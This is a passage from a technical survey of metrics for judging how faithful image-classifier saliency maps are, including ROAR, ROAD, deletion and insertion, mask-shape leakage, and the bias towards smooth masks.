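The other reason is that Input×Gradient and DeepSHAP produce negative scores, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first. These pixels should count against the class, but removing them could hardly raise the network's confidence on the 59 percent of pictures where it was already above 99 percent. Under LeRF, both methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 pictures where confidence was 80 percent or less.

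Tomsett and colleagues then compared the metrics picture by picture. The table gives rank correlations between two metrics' scores for the same method's maps, with the mean colour as the fill unless stated:

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Input×Gradient | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, mean colour and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
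| Single-pixel test and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Single-pixel test and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |

The LeRF rows are easy to misread because a large fall in confidence is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed the sign, which they do not mention, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means its maps tended to do badly in one order on the same pictures where they did well in the other. Some pictures are probably fragile, so confidence falls whichever pixels are removed. By the same reasoning, the negative values in the last row show slight agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues interpret them as disagreement.

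Fragile pictures would also explain why different methods' MoRF scores rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67, compared with only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel test. A high correlation of this kind is little evidence of whether the metric can separate good maps from bad ones.

The experiment covered one small network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as showing that metrics *can* be unreliable. They advise designers of new metrics to compare them directly with the old ones, test every variant of the settings and look for anything that could trick them, as the edge filter did. The missing ROAR results would probably not have brought agreement, because the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that rankings by ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion do not usually agree.

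### Disagreement on tables of data

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a similar comparison on tabular data, such as credit applications and the word counts of emails. They combined three attribution methods with four baselines, added random explanations, and ranked them all with three metrics. PGI disturbs the $k$ highest-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves. Ablation disturbs the features one after another and tracks the model's performance. The bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with that of the others, without removing anything, and favours the method closest to the rest.

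In one experiment with a known answer, they took the exact explanations of a simple linear model and shuffled a growing share of them, so that more and more belonged to the wrong example. A sound metric's score should worsen steadily as this share grows, but only ablation's did. The bottleneck distance hardly changed until they had shuffled more than half, and PGI did not track the shuffling consistently.

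PGI also depended heavily on its settings. Barr and colleagues used it to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a dataset of spam emails with 57 features. A baseline made of examples from the opposite class ranked first for $k$ up to 11, one made of training examples for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger $k$. The order also changed with the kind of disturbance, and with Gaussian noise, random explanations even scored better than those with the median baseline.

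Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics. But the two removal metrics, ablation and PGI, agreed on the top three explanations, and on their order, for all five datasets. They disagreed only lower in the rankings. The bottleneck distance produced a different top three. Barr and colleagues concede that this distance does not measure whether an explanation is good. If most of the candidates are bad, it will probably rank a bad one first.

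### Breast scans and the choice of settings

The most detailed recent case is the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues. They had 116 test scans and deleted patches in steps of 5 percent. These are the deletion scores for four fills, where lower is better. "Black" and "white" lie outside the range of any test scan, and "darkest value" is the minimum of the scan itself:

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
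|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both weight a transformer's attention by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues write that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. There is little evidence that the fill changes which method ranks first, because the same two methods lead in every column and their 95 percent intervals always overlap. The fill has a larger effect on how methods compare with chance. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than a random order with a black fill and clearly better with attention masking.

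The choice of class mattered more. Plain attention gives one map for all classes, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes for a fair comparison. Averaging moved Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336, tied for the best, to 0.475, the worst of any real method. Plain last-layer attention scored between the two, at 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from its maps being specific to a class. The comparison is not quite clean, because the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, while the ordinary ones discard negative values.

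Deletion and insertion ranked these class-independent maps differently too. Grad-SAM had the best deletion score, 0.403, but HiResCAM had the best insertion score, 0.568 against Grad-SAM's 0.539. Over only the first 30 percent of the deletion curve, Gradient Attention Rollout scored better than the ordinary Grad-CAM, 0.110 to 0.117, though the intervals again overlapped.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend using attention masking for transformers, ranking class-specific maps separately from other maps, and testing a map numerically before any clinician interprets it. They also say that scores are sensitive to patch size, though they did not report results for different sizes, and to whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. The two classes differ whenever the classifier is wrong, as it often was in this study. Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging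 the Black Box*, similarly warn that the number of pixels changed at each step can affect insertion and deletion scores.

### Different properties or noise

Metrics might disagree because each measures a different good property. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) develop this explanation in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They distinguish disagreement about what faithfulness is, disagreement about which claim an explanation makes, and error in measuring an agreed quantity. They attribute most of the conflict to the second. A map that marks some pixels may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the map alone doesn't show which.

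Two such tests can conflict without any noise. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on grass. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if it sees grass and at least one dog, 0.5 if it sees a dog without grass, and 0.1 if it sees no dog. One map marks the left dog and another marks the grass:

| Marked region | Probability without it | Probability with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.9 | 0.5 |
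| Grass | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The grass map is better if the tester removes the marked region, and the dog map is better if the tester keeps only that region. Both results are correct, so Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a test by what the explanation is for. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the purpose of that rule can help testers decide how to test those reasons fairly.

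This argument explains the conflict between MoRF and LeRF, but not the low alphas, which arose within a single metric with a single fill. Those may reflect noise, or one method may really be more faithful on some pictures and less on others. Also, if LeRF measures whether the surviving pixels are enough for the network, as the argument implies, edges may well be enough. An edge filter's map could then score very well without containing any information about the network.

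Repeating the test would help separate noise from real differences. Tomsett and colleagues saw no need to repeat it because their maps and model never change, but random colours differ from run to run. If two metrics each correlate at only 0.6 with a repeat of themselves, they can't be expected to correlate much above 0.6 with each other, even if they measure the same thing. A correlation far below that limit would suggest that they measure different properties.

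Metrics that test the same claim should also agree with each other more than with other metrics, even when the fill or the dataset changes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses correlations between metrics this way to find which are redundant and which measure something different. Ablation and PGI both disturb the features that an explanation ranks highest, and their shared winners fit this pattern.

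The most direct evidence would come from models whose workings are known. If a classifier accepts either of two identical cues, a map that marks only one of them should score well when the tester keeps the marked region and badly when the tester removes it. Metrics that conflict in this predicted way are measuring different things. This does not explain PGI's failure to follow the shuffled explanations, because an explanation that belongs to another example is worse under any of these claims. Some of the conflict between removal orders may also come from the fill. ROAD later reduced that conflict by changing how the missing pixels were replaced, which would be surprising if the two orders disagreed only because they measure different properties.

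## ROAD: hiding the shape of the removed pixels (2022)

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces class information leakage, in which the shape of the removed region reveals the class, whatever pixels remain. In its example, a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, so ROAR removes it from every picture and trains a new network on what remains. The new network can still tell the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

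Leakage can also give a bad map a good score. Suppose the tester removes the least relevant pixels first, and a map always ranks the top of the picture as least relevant for one class and the bottom as least relevant for the other. A retrained network can then separate the classes perfectly by the location of the gap. The map gets the best possible score even though it marks nothing the original network used.

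*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had described a related problem in attribution methods that train one network to select a few features and another to predict the class from the selection. With ten classes, the first network could keep pixel 1 for the first class, pixel 2 for the second, and so on. The second network could then predict the class from the position of the remaining pixel alone, without using its value. Rong and colleagues showed that the tests have the same weakness.

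### Classifying pictures from the masks alone

To test how much a real mask reveals about a picture's class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that recorded which pixels a saliency map ranked highest. The maps came from eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each on its own and combined with SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad or VarGrad. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, the network classified almost 80 percent of test pictures correctly, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full pictures and 10 percent for random guessing.

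ROAR uses accuracy on the altered pictures to measure what the remaining pixels contain, but the new network may be getting much of that accuracy from the outline of the removed pixels. This is not necessarily a fault in the maps, since a map that outlines a horse will produce a horse-shaped mask.

*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found similar effects on small artificial datasets built from logical rules. Masks from several methods rarely carried extra information about the label on the simple datasets, but consistently did on the more complex ones.

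### The mutual information identity

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of accuracy with mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If "left" and "right" are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty before seeing the picture. A picture that shows which is correct removes all of that uncertainty, and an unrelated picture removes none.

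More mutual information between the pictures and the classes almost always allows higher accuracy, but it doesn't determine the accuracy exactly. With two equally common classes and half a bit of mutual information, the best possible classifier's accuracy can be anywhere from 75 to 89 percent.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the picture after the tester has removed the marked pixels and filled the gaps. Then

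$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

Here $I$ stands for mutual information, and the vertical bar means "given". Feature information is what the filled picture adds about the class once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask adds about the class once the filled picture is known.

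In the left-or-right example, suppose the background is plain and the map marks exactly the object. The terms, in bits, then depend on the fill:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour that stands out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A perfect match for the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining pixels are the same plain background in both rows and contain no information about the class. A retrained network can still reach 100 percent accuracy with the visible fill, but only chance accuracy with the invisible one. Chance accuracy is the correct result when the saliency map has marked every relevant pixel.

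A constant fill makes the mitigator vanish because the mask is visible in the filled picture. Anyone can recover it by looking for the fill colour, so being given the mask as well adds nothing. In symbols, if $H(M\mid x')$ is the uncertainty about the mask that remains after seeing the picture, then

$$0 \le I(C;M\mid x') \le H(M\mid x') = 0$$

and nothing offsets the mask information. To check that real pictures come close to this case, Rong and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers to say, pixel by pixel, which parts of a picture were fill. When the fill was the mean colour, it made almost no mistakes.

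ROAD fills in the removed pixels so that the mask is hard to recover. The fill can't always hide the mask completely, because if the mask and the picture both depend on the class, they must share some information about it. Rong and colleagues therefore try to minimize the shared information.

Their argument applies to retrained networks, which can learn what the holes mean. They extend the conclusion to tests without retraining, such as Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion, but the network in those tests hasn't been trained to connect a hole on the left with the answer "left". A hole may still resemble something the network has learned to recognize, as the oval patch resembles a balloon. Distribution shift is probably the larger problem in those tests.

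### Noisy linear imputation

The fill that Rong and colleagues propose estimates each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours (above, below, left and right) each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

The weights add up to 1. Direct neighbours count twice as much because a diagonal neighbour is two steps away on the pixel grid. If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is

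$$\frac{4 \times 0.6}{6} + \frac{4 \times 0.3}{12} = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$$

When two missing pixels are next to each other, each estimate depends on the other. Suppose the pixel to the right of this one is missing too, and all of that pixel's neighbours further to the right have the value 0.3. Calling the two unknowns $a$ and $b$, the rule gives

$$a = 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.1 + \frac{b - 0}{6} - 0 \quad\text{with}\quad b = 0.3 + \frac{a}{6}$$

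In the first equation, the three remaining direct neighbours contribute $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, the diagonal neighbours contribute 0.1, and the missing neighbour contributes $b/6$. This gives $a = 0.4 + b/6$, and solving the equations together gives $a \approx 0.46$ and $b \approx 0.38$.

A picture with thousands of missing pixels gives thousands of such equations. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so the system is sparse (almost all of its coefficients are zero) and a computer can solve it quickly. Finally, ROAD adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, a network could learn to spot filled pixels because they are exact averages of their neighbours.

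The method works because nearby pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The fill therefore restores scattered pixels fairly well, but in the middle of a large gap it produces only a smooth blend of the colours at the edge. Removing the same number of pixels can destroy very different amounts of information, depending on how the map spreads them.

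### The ROAD procedure and its results

ROAD combines this fill with a test that needs no retraining:

1. Compute a saliency map for every test picture with the original network.
2. Remove the highest-ranked 10 percent of pixels and fill the gaps by noisy linear imputation.
3. Run the original network on the filled pictures and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for larger shares, up to 90 percent.
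5. Do the same with the least relevant pixels first.

Rong and colleagues ranked their eight methods at each removal level and compared the rankings that different tests produced. These are the rank correlations on CIFAR-10:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
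| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the constant fill, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings. In the retrained tests of the Integrated Gradients family, the SmoothGrad version came last in MoRF and first in LeRF. With the linear fill, the SmoothGrad version came first in both orders, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad far ahead of the rest on other datasets. The fill can't fully explain why their results differ from these, since plain Integrated Gradients led under MoRF even with the constant fill.

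The last two rows of the table support leaving out retraining. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same graphics card. ROAD's MoRF ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking from the retrained test using the linear fill, but only 0.66 with the ranking from the original ROAR, so ROAD is not simply a faster way to get ROAR's ranking.

The accuracies behind the rankings show how much distribution shift remains. These are the figures, in percent, for Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad with the most relevant pixels removed first:

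| Pixels removed | Constant fill, original network | Constant fill, retrained | Linear fill, original network | Linear fill, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.06 | 74.94 | 67.66 | 69.72 |
| 50% | 14.67 | 74.95 | 45.63 | 67.52 |
| 90% | 10.90 | 65.18 | 24.55 | 60.37 |

At 10 percent removal, retraining raises accuracy by 31 points with the constant fill but only 2 points with the linear fill, so the original network can evidently handle a few linearly filled pixels. With the linear fill, the gain from retraining grows to 22 points at 50 percent removal and 36 points at 90 percent, so the images are again unlike those the network learned to handle. ROAD reduces distribution shift a great deal when few pixels are removed, but much less when most are.

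The results in the retrained columns are consistent with leakage. With the constant fill, accuracy is the same whether 10 or 50 percent of the pixels are missing, as expected if the network can identify the class from the shape of the removed pixels. The linear fill lowers accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

### Where the agreement breaks down

Rong and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so their results show that ROAD is more consistent than its predecessors on CIFAR-10, but not whether the methods it ranks highest are more faithful. They also don't think the two removal orders should agree perfectly, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

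The evidence for consistency is also narrow. The eight methods are two basic methods in four versions each. Two unrelated rankings of eight items would have a correlation of 0.61 or higher by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. Rong and colleagues report error margins of about 0.01, but these come from repeated runs and don't show how the result would change with other methods or networks.

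Rong and colleagues also tested Food-101, using a ResNet-50 and larger photographs, and trained over 1,000 networks. On this dataset, the linear fill no longer made ROAD's rankings more consistent between the two removal orders. With retraining, it raised the correlation between the orders from −0.26 to 0.26, but without retraining, which is how ROAD works, the correlation fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the curves are so close together that small differences can change the ranking. That is a good reason to distrust the ranking from either fill. The case for skipping retraining held up better, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.81 in both orders.

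Rong and colleagues also filled the gaps with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. The GAN hid the mask better than the linear fill did. If leakage were the main cause of the conflict between removal orders, the GAN should have brought them closer together than the linear fill had. Instead, the correlation between them on CIFAR-10 was 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. Rong and colleagues note that the GAN sometimes adds false features, such as new markings on a dog, and does poorly when many pixels are missing. These flaws may explain the result, but they also mean that hiding the mask is not enough to make the removal orders agree.

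In the ROAD paper's full table of correlations, the closest match between opposite removal orders on CIFAR-10 was 0.81, between ROAD's LeRF ranking and the MoRF ranking from a constant fill without retraining, the kind of test that ROAD was meant to replace. It is hard to see why these two rankings should agree better than ROAD's own two orders, which is a reason not to read too much into any single correlation.

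Rong and colleagues acknowledge that some inconsistencies remain among the eight methods. Their account of the Guided Backpropagation family is unclear because they list its VarGrad version both among the best methods and among those that do badly in both orders.

### Masks that carry no class information

ROAD tries to hide the mask information without removing it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, reduce the mask information to zero by choosing masks that don't depend on the picture. They divide each picture into a fixed grid of patches, blank one patch at a time and record how far the class score drops. A saliency map does well if its totals for the patches rank them in the same order as these drops.

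A constant fill is harmless here because the same patches are removed for every class. To handle distribution shift, Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune the network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked. They then use this one network to evaluate every attribution method, as Zheng and colleagues do in F-Fidelity.

The test is coarser, however, and can't distinguish between maps that differ only within a patch. It also never removes two patches together, so it can miss evidence that appears twice in a picture. The extra training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50, whose accuracy on intact pictures changed only from 76.12 to 76.92 percent.

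### Filled pixels are not absent pixels

ROAD still gives the network a complete image, with smooth patches of colour in place of the removed pixels. These patches may themselves be evidence for a class, such as one that often appears against sky or water. The score therefore measures the effect of replacing the original pixels with plausible substitutes.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that convolutional networks need an unbroken grid of pixels, so a tester can only replace pixels with other values. With a vision transformer, the tester can leave patches out altogether, as Poolpol and colleagues did with attention masking. But a network trained on complete sets of patches may still react to an incomplete set, and the pattern of remaining patches can still reveal the mask.

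The right fill for removed pixels may also depend on the attribution method. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, most methods measure importance relative to a baseline, and testing their maps with a different fill can bias the result. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline explains why the model's output differs from its output for a black image, but ROAD doesn't replace pixels with black. The objection has some merit, but following it would require a different test for each baseline, so the scores would no longer be comparable.

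Choosing a fill is even harder for medical images, because a dark or smooth area can be a symptom and it is unclear which values are neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared several fills, including the mean of the image and the average of healthy training samples, and found that the results varied with the fill.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, add that ROAD works only for images, since words and table columns have no neighbours to average. They also object that it removes each pixel completely or not at all. For example, if two pictures from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, one map might score these pixels 1 and 2, and another 2 and 1. A retrained network can tell the pictures apart until both pixels are removed, so the two maps get the same result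 even though only the first map's scores match the differences. But this example assumes retraining, which ROAD leaves out, and the original network might well react more strongly to losing the second pixel.

### Why researchers choose ROAD today

Recent papers mostly choose ROAD for its fill and its speed. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on vision systems for vehicles, prefers ROAD to deletion and insertion because it avoids distribution shift, and to ROAR because it needs no retraining. *H-Sets* gives the same two reasons. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) calls ROAD stable and efficient, and says its results are consistent in both removal orders.

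These descriptions somewhat overstate ROAD's benefits. The CIFAR-10 accuracies show that the shift becomes large again once half the pixels are missing, and the two orders did not agree on Food-101. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* more carefully presents ROAD as a complement to deletion and insertion that reduces some artifacts but does not remove every distribution shift.

Its results on satellite images of burn scars are a best case for consistency, because both removal orders rank all nine methods identically. But some of the scores are very close. Under LeRF, for example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.623 and DeepSHAP 0.622, with a reported variability of about 0.01.

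Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, chose ROAD to reduce leakage through the shape of the removed pixels. Their method is a variant of Integrated Gradients that brings in the coarse structure of an image before the fine detail. They tested ten methods on ImageNet with three networks and published the MoRF and LeRF scores. The two rankings these scores produce have a correlation of 0.31 for ResNet-18, 0.45 for VGG-16 and 0.54 for InceptionV3. On ResNet-18, SAMP ranked fourth of the ten methods in MoRF and last in LeRF.

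Like Domeniconi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also report the difference between the two scores. Kim and colleagues' own method had the best difference on all three networks and was first or second in each order, so the difference is not misleading about the winner. For a method like SAMP, though, it hides the disagreement between the two orders. *H-Sets* reports only the MoRF order, so readers cannot check for such a conflict.

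## Blurring a map improves its ROAR and ROAD scores (2023)

ROAD makes the outline of the removed pixels harder to see, but its score still depends on whether those pixels are scattered or bunched together. Song, Cha and Seo traced a bias in both ROAR and ROAD to this difference. They first posted *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* in 2023 and published a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. When they altered saliency maps without using the network, for example by blurring them, the scores usually improved.

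### The data processing inequality

Their argument rests on a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. If $F$ is the model, $E$ is its saliency map and $k$ is an alteration that uses nothing but the map, then

$$I(F;k(E)) \le I(F;E)$$

where $I$ again stands for mutual information. Suppose someone has a map and has to guess which of two networks it came from. Blurring the map may destroy a clue, but it can't create one. So if blurring improves a map's ROAR score, the improvement can't mean that the map now contains more information about the model.

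Song and colleagues give an example with two pixels. Let each pixel be 0 or 1 at random, independently of the other, and let the correct label always equal pixel 1. The original map marks whichever pixel the model uses, and the altered map always marks pixel 1. ROAR removes the marked pixel and trains a new network on the other one:

| Pixel the model uses | Accuracy after retraining, original map | Accuracy after retraining, altered map |
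|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pixel 2 | 100% | 50% |

If the model is equally likely to use either pixel, the original map provides one bit of information about the model and the altered map provides none. Yet the altered map gets the better score because its average accuracy is lower, 50 percent against 75. Whoever chose the rule "always mark pixel 1" knew where the label was, and this information about the data improves the ROAR score even though it reveals nothing about the model.

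But the inequality doesn't prove that a metric is faulty. Reversing the order of a map's scores also doesn't use the model, and it loses no information since it can be undone. A good metric should still rate the two maps differently, because readers take a high score in a map to mean that the pixel matters.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that an encrypted message in principle contains as much information as the plain text, but most readers can't use it until someone decrypts it. Blurring might likewise make a map's information easier to use, which would justify the better score.

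### Blurred maps and random blocks

Song and colleagues tested two alterations on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). A Gaussian blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest score nearby. The table shows how often each alteration improved the result:

| Alteration | ROAR | ROAD |
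|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76 of 81 comparisons | 78 of 81 |
| Max-pooling | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

A simpler experiment shows that bunching the removed pixels together can by itself produce a good score. Retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when half of each CUB-200 picture was removed as randomly scattered pixels, but only 28 percent when half was removed as a single block in a random position. Neither procedure uses the network or the picture's content to choose which pixels to remove, so the 43-point gap comes entirely from their arrangement.

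This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar. When scattered pixels are removed, most of their neighbours remain, and a retrained network can learn to use those instead. Removing a block may take out a bird's whole head, along with the nearby pixels that would have helped the network. ROAD's fill doesn't remove this difference, because it restores scattered pixels much better than large gaps.

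To measure how smooth a mask is, Song and colleagues used total variation. In its simplest form this is

$$\text{TV} = \sum_{i,j}\left(|m_{i+1,j}-m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1}-m_{i,j}|\right)$$

where $m$ is 1 for a removed pixel and 0 for any other. For a black-and-white mask, it counts the neighbouring pairs in which one pixel is missing and the other is not. In a 4 by 4 picture with eight pixels removed, a checkerboard pattern has a total variation of 24, and removing the left half gives only 4.

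Across the attribution methods, lower total variation went with lower accuracy after retraining, which is a better ROAR score. A straight-line fit had an $R^2$ above 0.8 for every dataset and removal level, so smoothness accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the scores. This correlation could also arise if the more faithful methods happened to produce smoother maps. A few methods far from the rest can also raise $R^2$, and squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad were far ahead of the others in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. The random blocks are stronger evidence of bias because they can't be faithful to anything.

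### Whether blurring improves the maps themselves

Blurring could also improve a map by averaging out errors. Suppose every pixel on an object has a true importance of 1 and every background pixel 0, and each score in the map is the true importance plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A given object pixel then outranks a given background pixel 76 percent of the time. Replacing each score with the average over a 3 by 3 square raises this to 98 percent for squares that don't cross the object's edge, even though blurring adds no information about the model.

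In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues argue that gradient maps contain noise of this kind. They found that max-pooling layers in convolutional networks add a fine checkerboard pattern to the gradients, even in an untrained network. Replacing those layers with average-pooling reduced the pattern. They also used gradients to predict how changing the input would affect the network's output, and the prediction was almost as accurate after they filtered out the fine detail. The fine detail therefore seems to contribute little to what a gradient is supposed to measure.

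Their method, FORGrad, filters this detail out of the gradients. These are its insertion scores minus its deletion scores for a ResNet50 on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, where higher is better:

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

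The gains are weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the amount of filtering that maximised this same score, though on other photographs. Methods that had failed the test with randomised network weights still failed it after filtering. This is expected from the data processing inequality, since filtering a map can't add information about the model that the map lacked.

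They also report $\mu$Fidelity, which has the opposite bias. It blanks random sets of pixels and measures whether the model's output falls most for the sets the map scores highest. Random maps with more fine detail did better on it, and FORGrad hardly changed most methods' $\mu$Fidelity scores. RISE, whose maps are very smooth, had the best insertion-minus-deletion score in the comparison (0.41) and the worst $\mu$Fidelity (0.34).

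A test that removes nothing from the image gives better evidence that blurring can help. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) places pictures of different classes in a grid and checks whether the map for one class highlights the right picture. Blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient improved the results significantly, particularly for networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values. Blurring did not help Input×Gradient on a ResNet-18. In a related test, it lowered the scores somewhat because the highlights spread into neighbouring pictures.

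Some of the improvement on ROAR may therefore be real. But ROAR can't be used to tell how much, because blurring would improve the score even if it made the map no more accurate.

### What this means for earlier winners

Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the picture. They left it to future work to explain why this happened and why it helped. The bias towards smooth masks is plausibly part of the answer, since removing a whole object leaves a large connected hole.

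The smoothness of the holes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a hole on the object should lower accuracy more than one in a random place. To separate the two effects, a tester could swap the maps between pictures, removing pixels from each picture according to another picture's map. The holes would be just as smooth but would no longer follow the object. If accuracy fell almost as far as before, finding the object would contribute little to the good score.

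Grad-CAM was an exception in the blurring experiments because blurring barely changes its coarse, already smooth maps. This smoothness also gives Grad-CAM a built-in advantage over pixel-level methods, so its good ROAR results on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret without measuring how smooth the maps are.

One earlier result doesn't fit the bias. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, the noisier maps got better ROAR scores. The CUB-200 experiment makes it less likely that this happened because scattered holes do more damage after retraining. Another possible cause is that the mask's shape leaks the class. Unlike a block in a random position, a clean Grad-CAM hole may follow the object closely enough to reveal its class, and noise would break up that outline.

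Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of smoothness beside the ROAR or ROAD score, so that readers can see whether a method did better than its smoothness would predict. They don't advise researchers to abandon either metric. They also warn that the bias may take different forms in data other than images.

Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, and they expect removal guided by a faithful map to lower accuracy much more than random removal does. On CUB-200, a random block would easily meet that standard. A fairer comparison would use random blocks, or random maps with the same total variation as the map under test.

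Kim and colleagues also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, where their coarse-to-fine version of Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy to about 30 percent when 50 percent of pixels were removed, more than any competing method did. They conclude that their method is the most accurate at finding the features essential to the model's decision. But bringing in coarse structure first could also produce smoother maps, which might explain some of the method's lead.

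### GOAR: changing pictures without removing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues proposed Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR) at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. They object that ROAR's result depends on describing a picture by its pixels. Suppose two 64-pixel pictures differ by the same amount in every pixel. A tester has to remove all 64 pixels to make the pictures identical. If the tester instead describes each picture by its average brightness and 63 other numbers that the two pictures share, removing the average brightness is enough, even though the pictures themselves haven't changed.

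GOAR therefore shifts the whole picture instead of deleting pixels:

1. Compute a saliency map for every picture.
2. Subtract a multiple of the map from the picture.
3. Add a little noise, and use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to turn the result back into a realistic picture.
4. Train a new network on the altered pictures and record which ones it gets wrong.
5. Repeat with larger multiples, and count every picture that a network has got wrong at least once.

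The count is cumulative because a large shift can make the classes distinguishable again. If one class is centred on +1 and the other on −1, moving each by 1 towards the other puts both at 0, but moving each by 2 swaps them.

In a test on artificial data, each example had 64 values, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a variance of 0.3. Park and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the gradient, which points in the correct direction here. The noisier maps scored worse on GOAR, but all the maps scored the same on ROAR and ROAD. A single remaining value identifies the class about 97 percent of the time, so accuracy hardly falls until nearly all the values are removed.

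All 64 values are equally important, so no order of removal is better than another, and a test of rankings should show no difference. The result is therefore less of a problem for ROAR than it seems. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable for ranking individual pixels.

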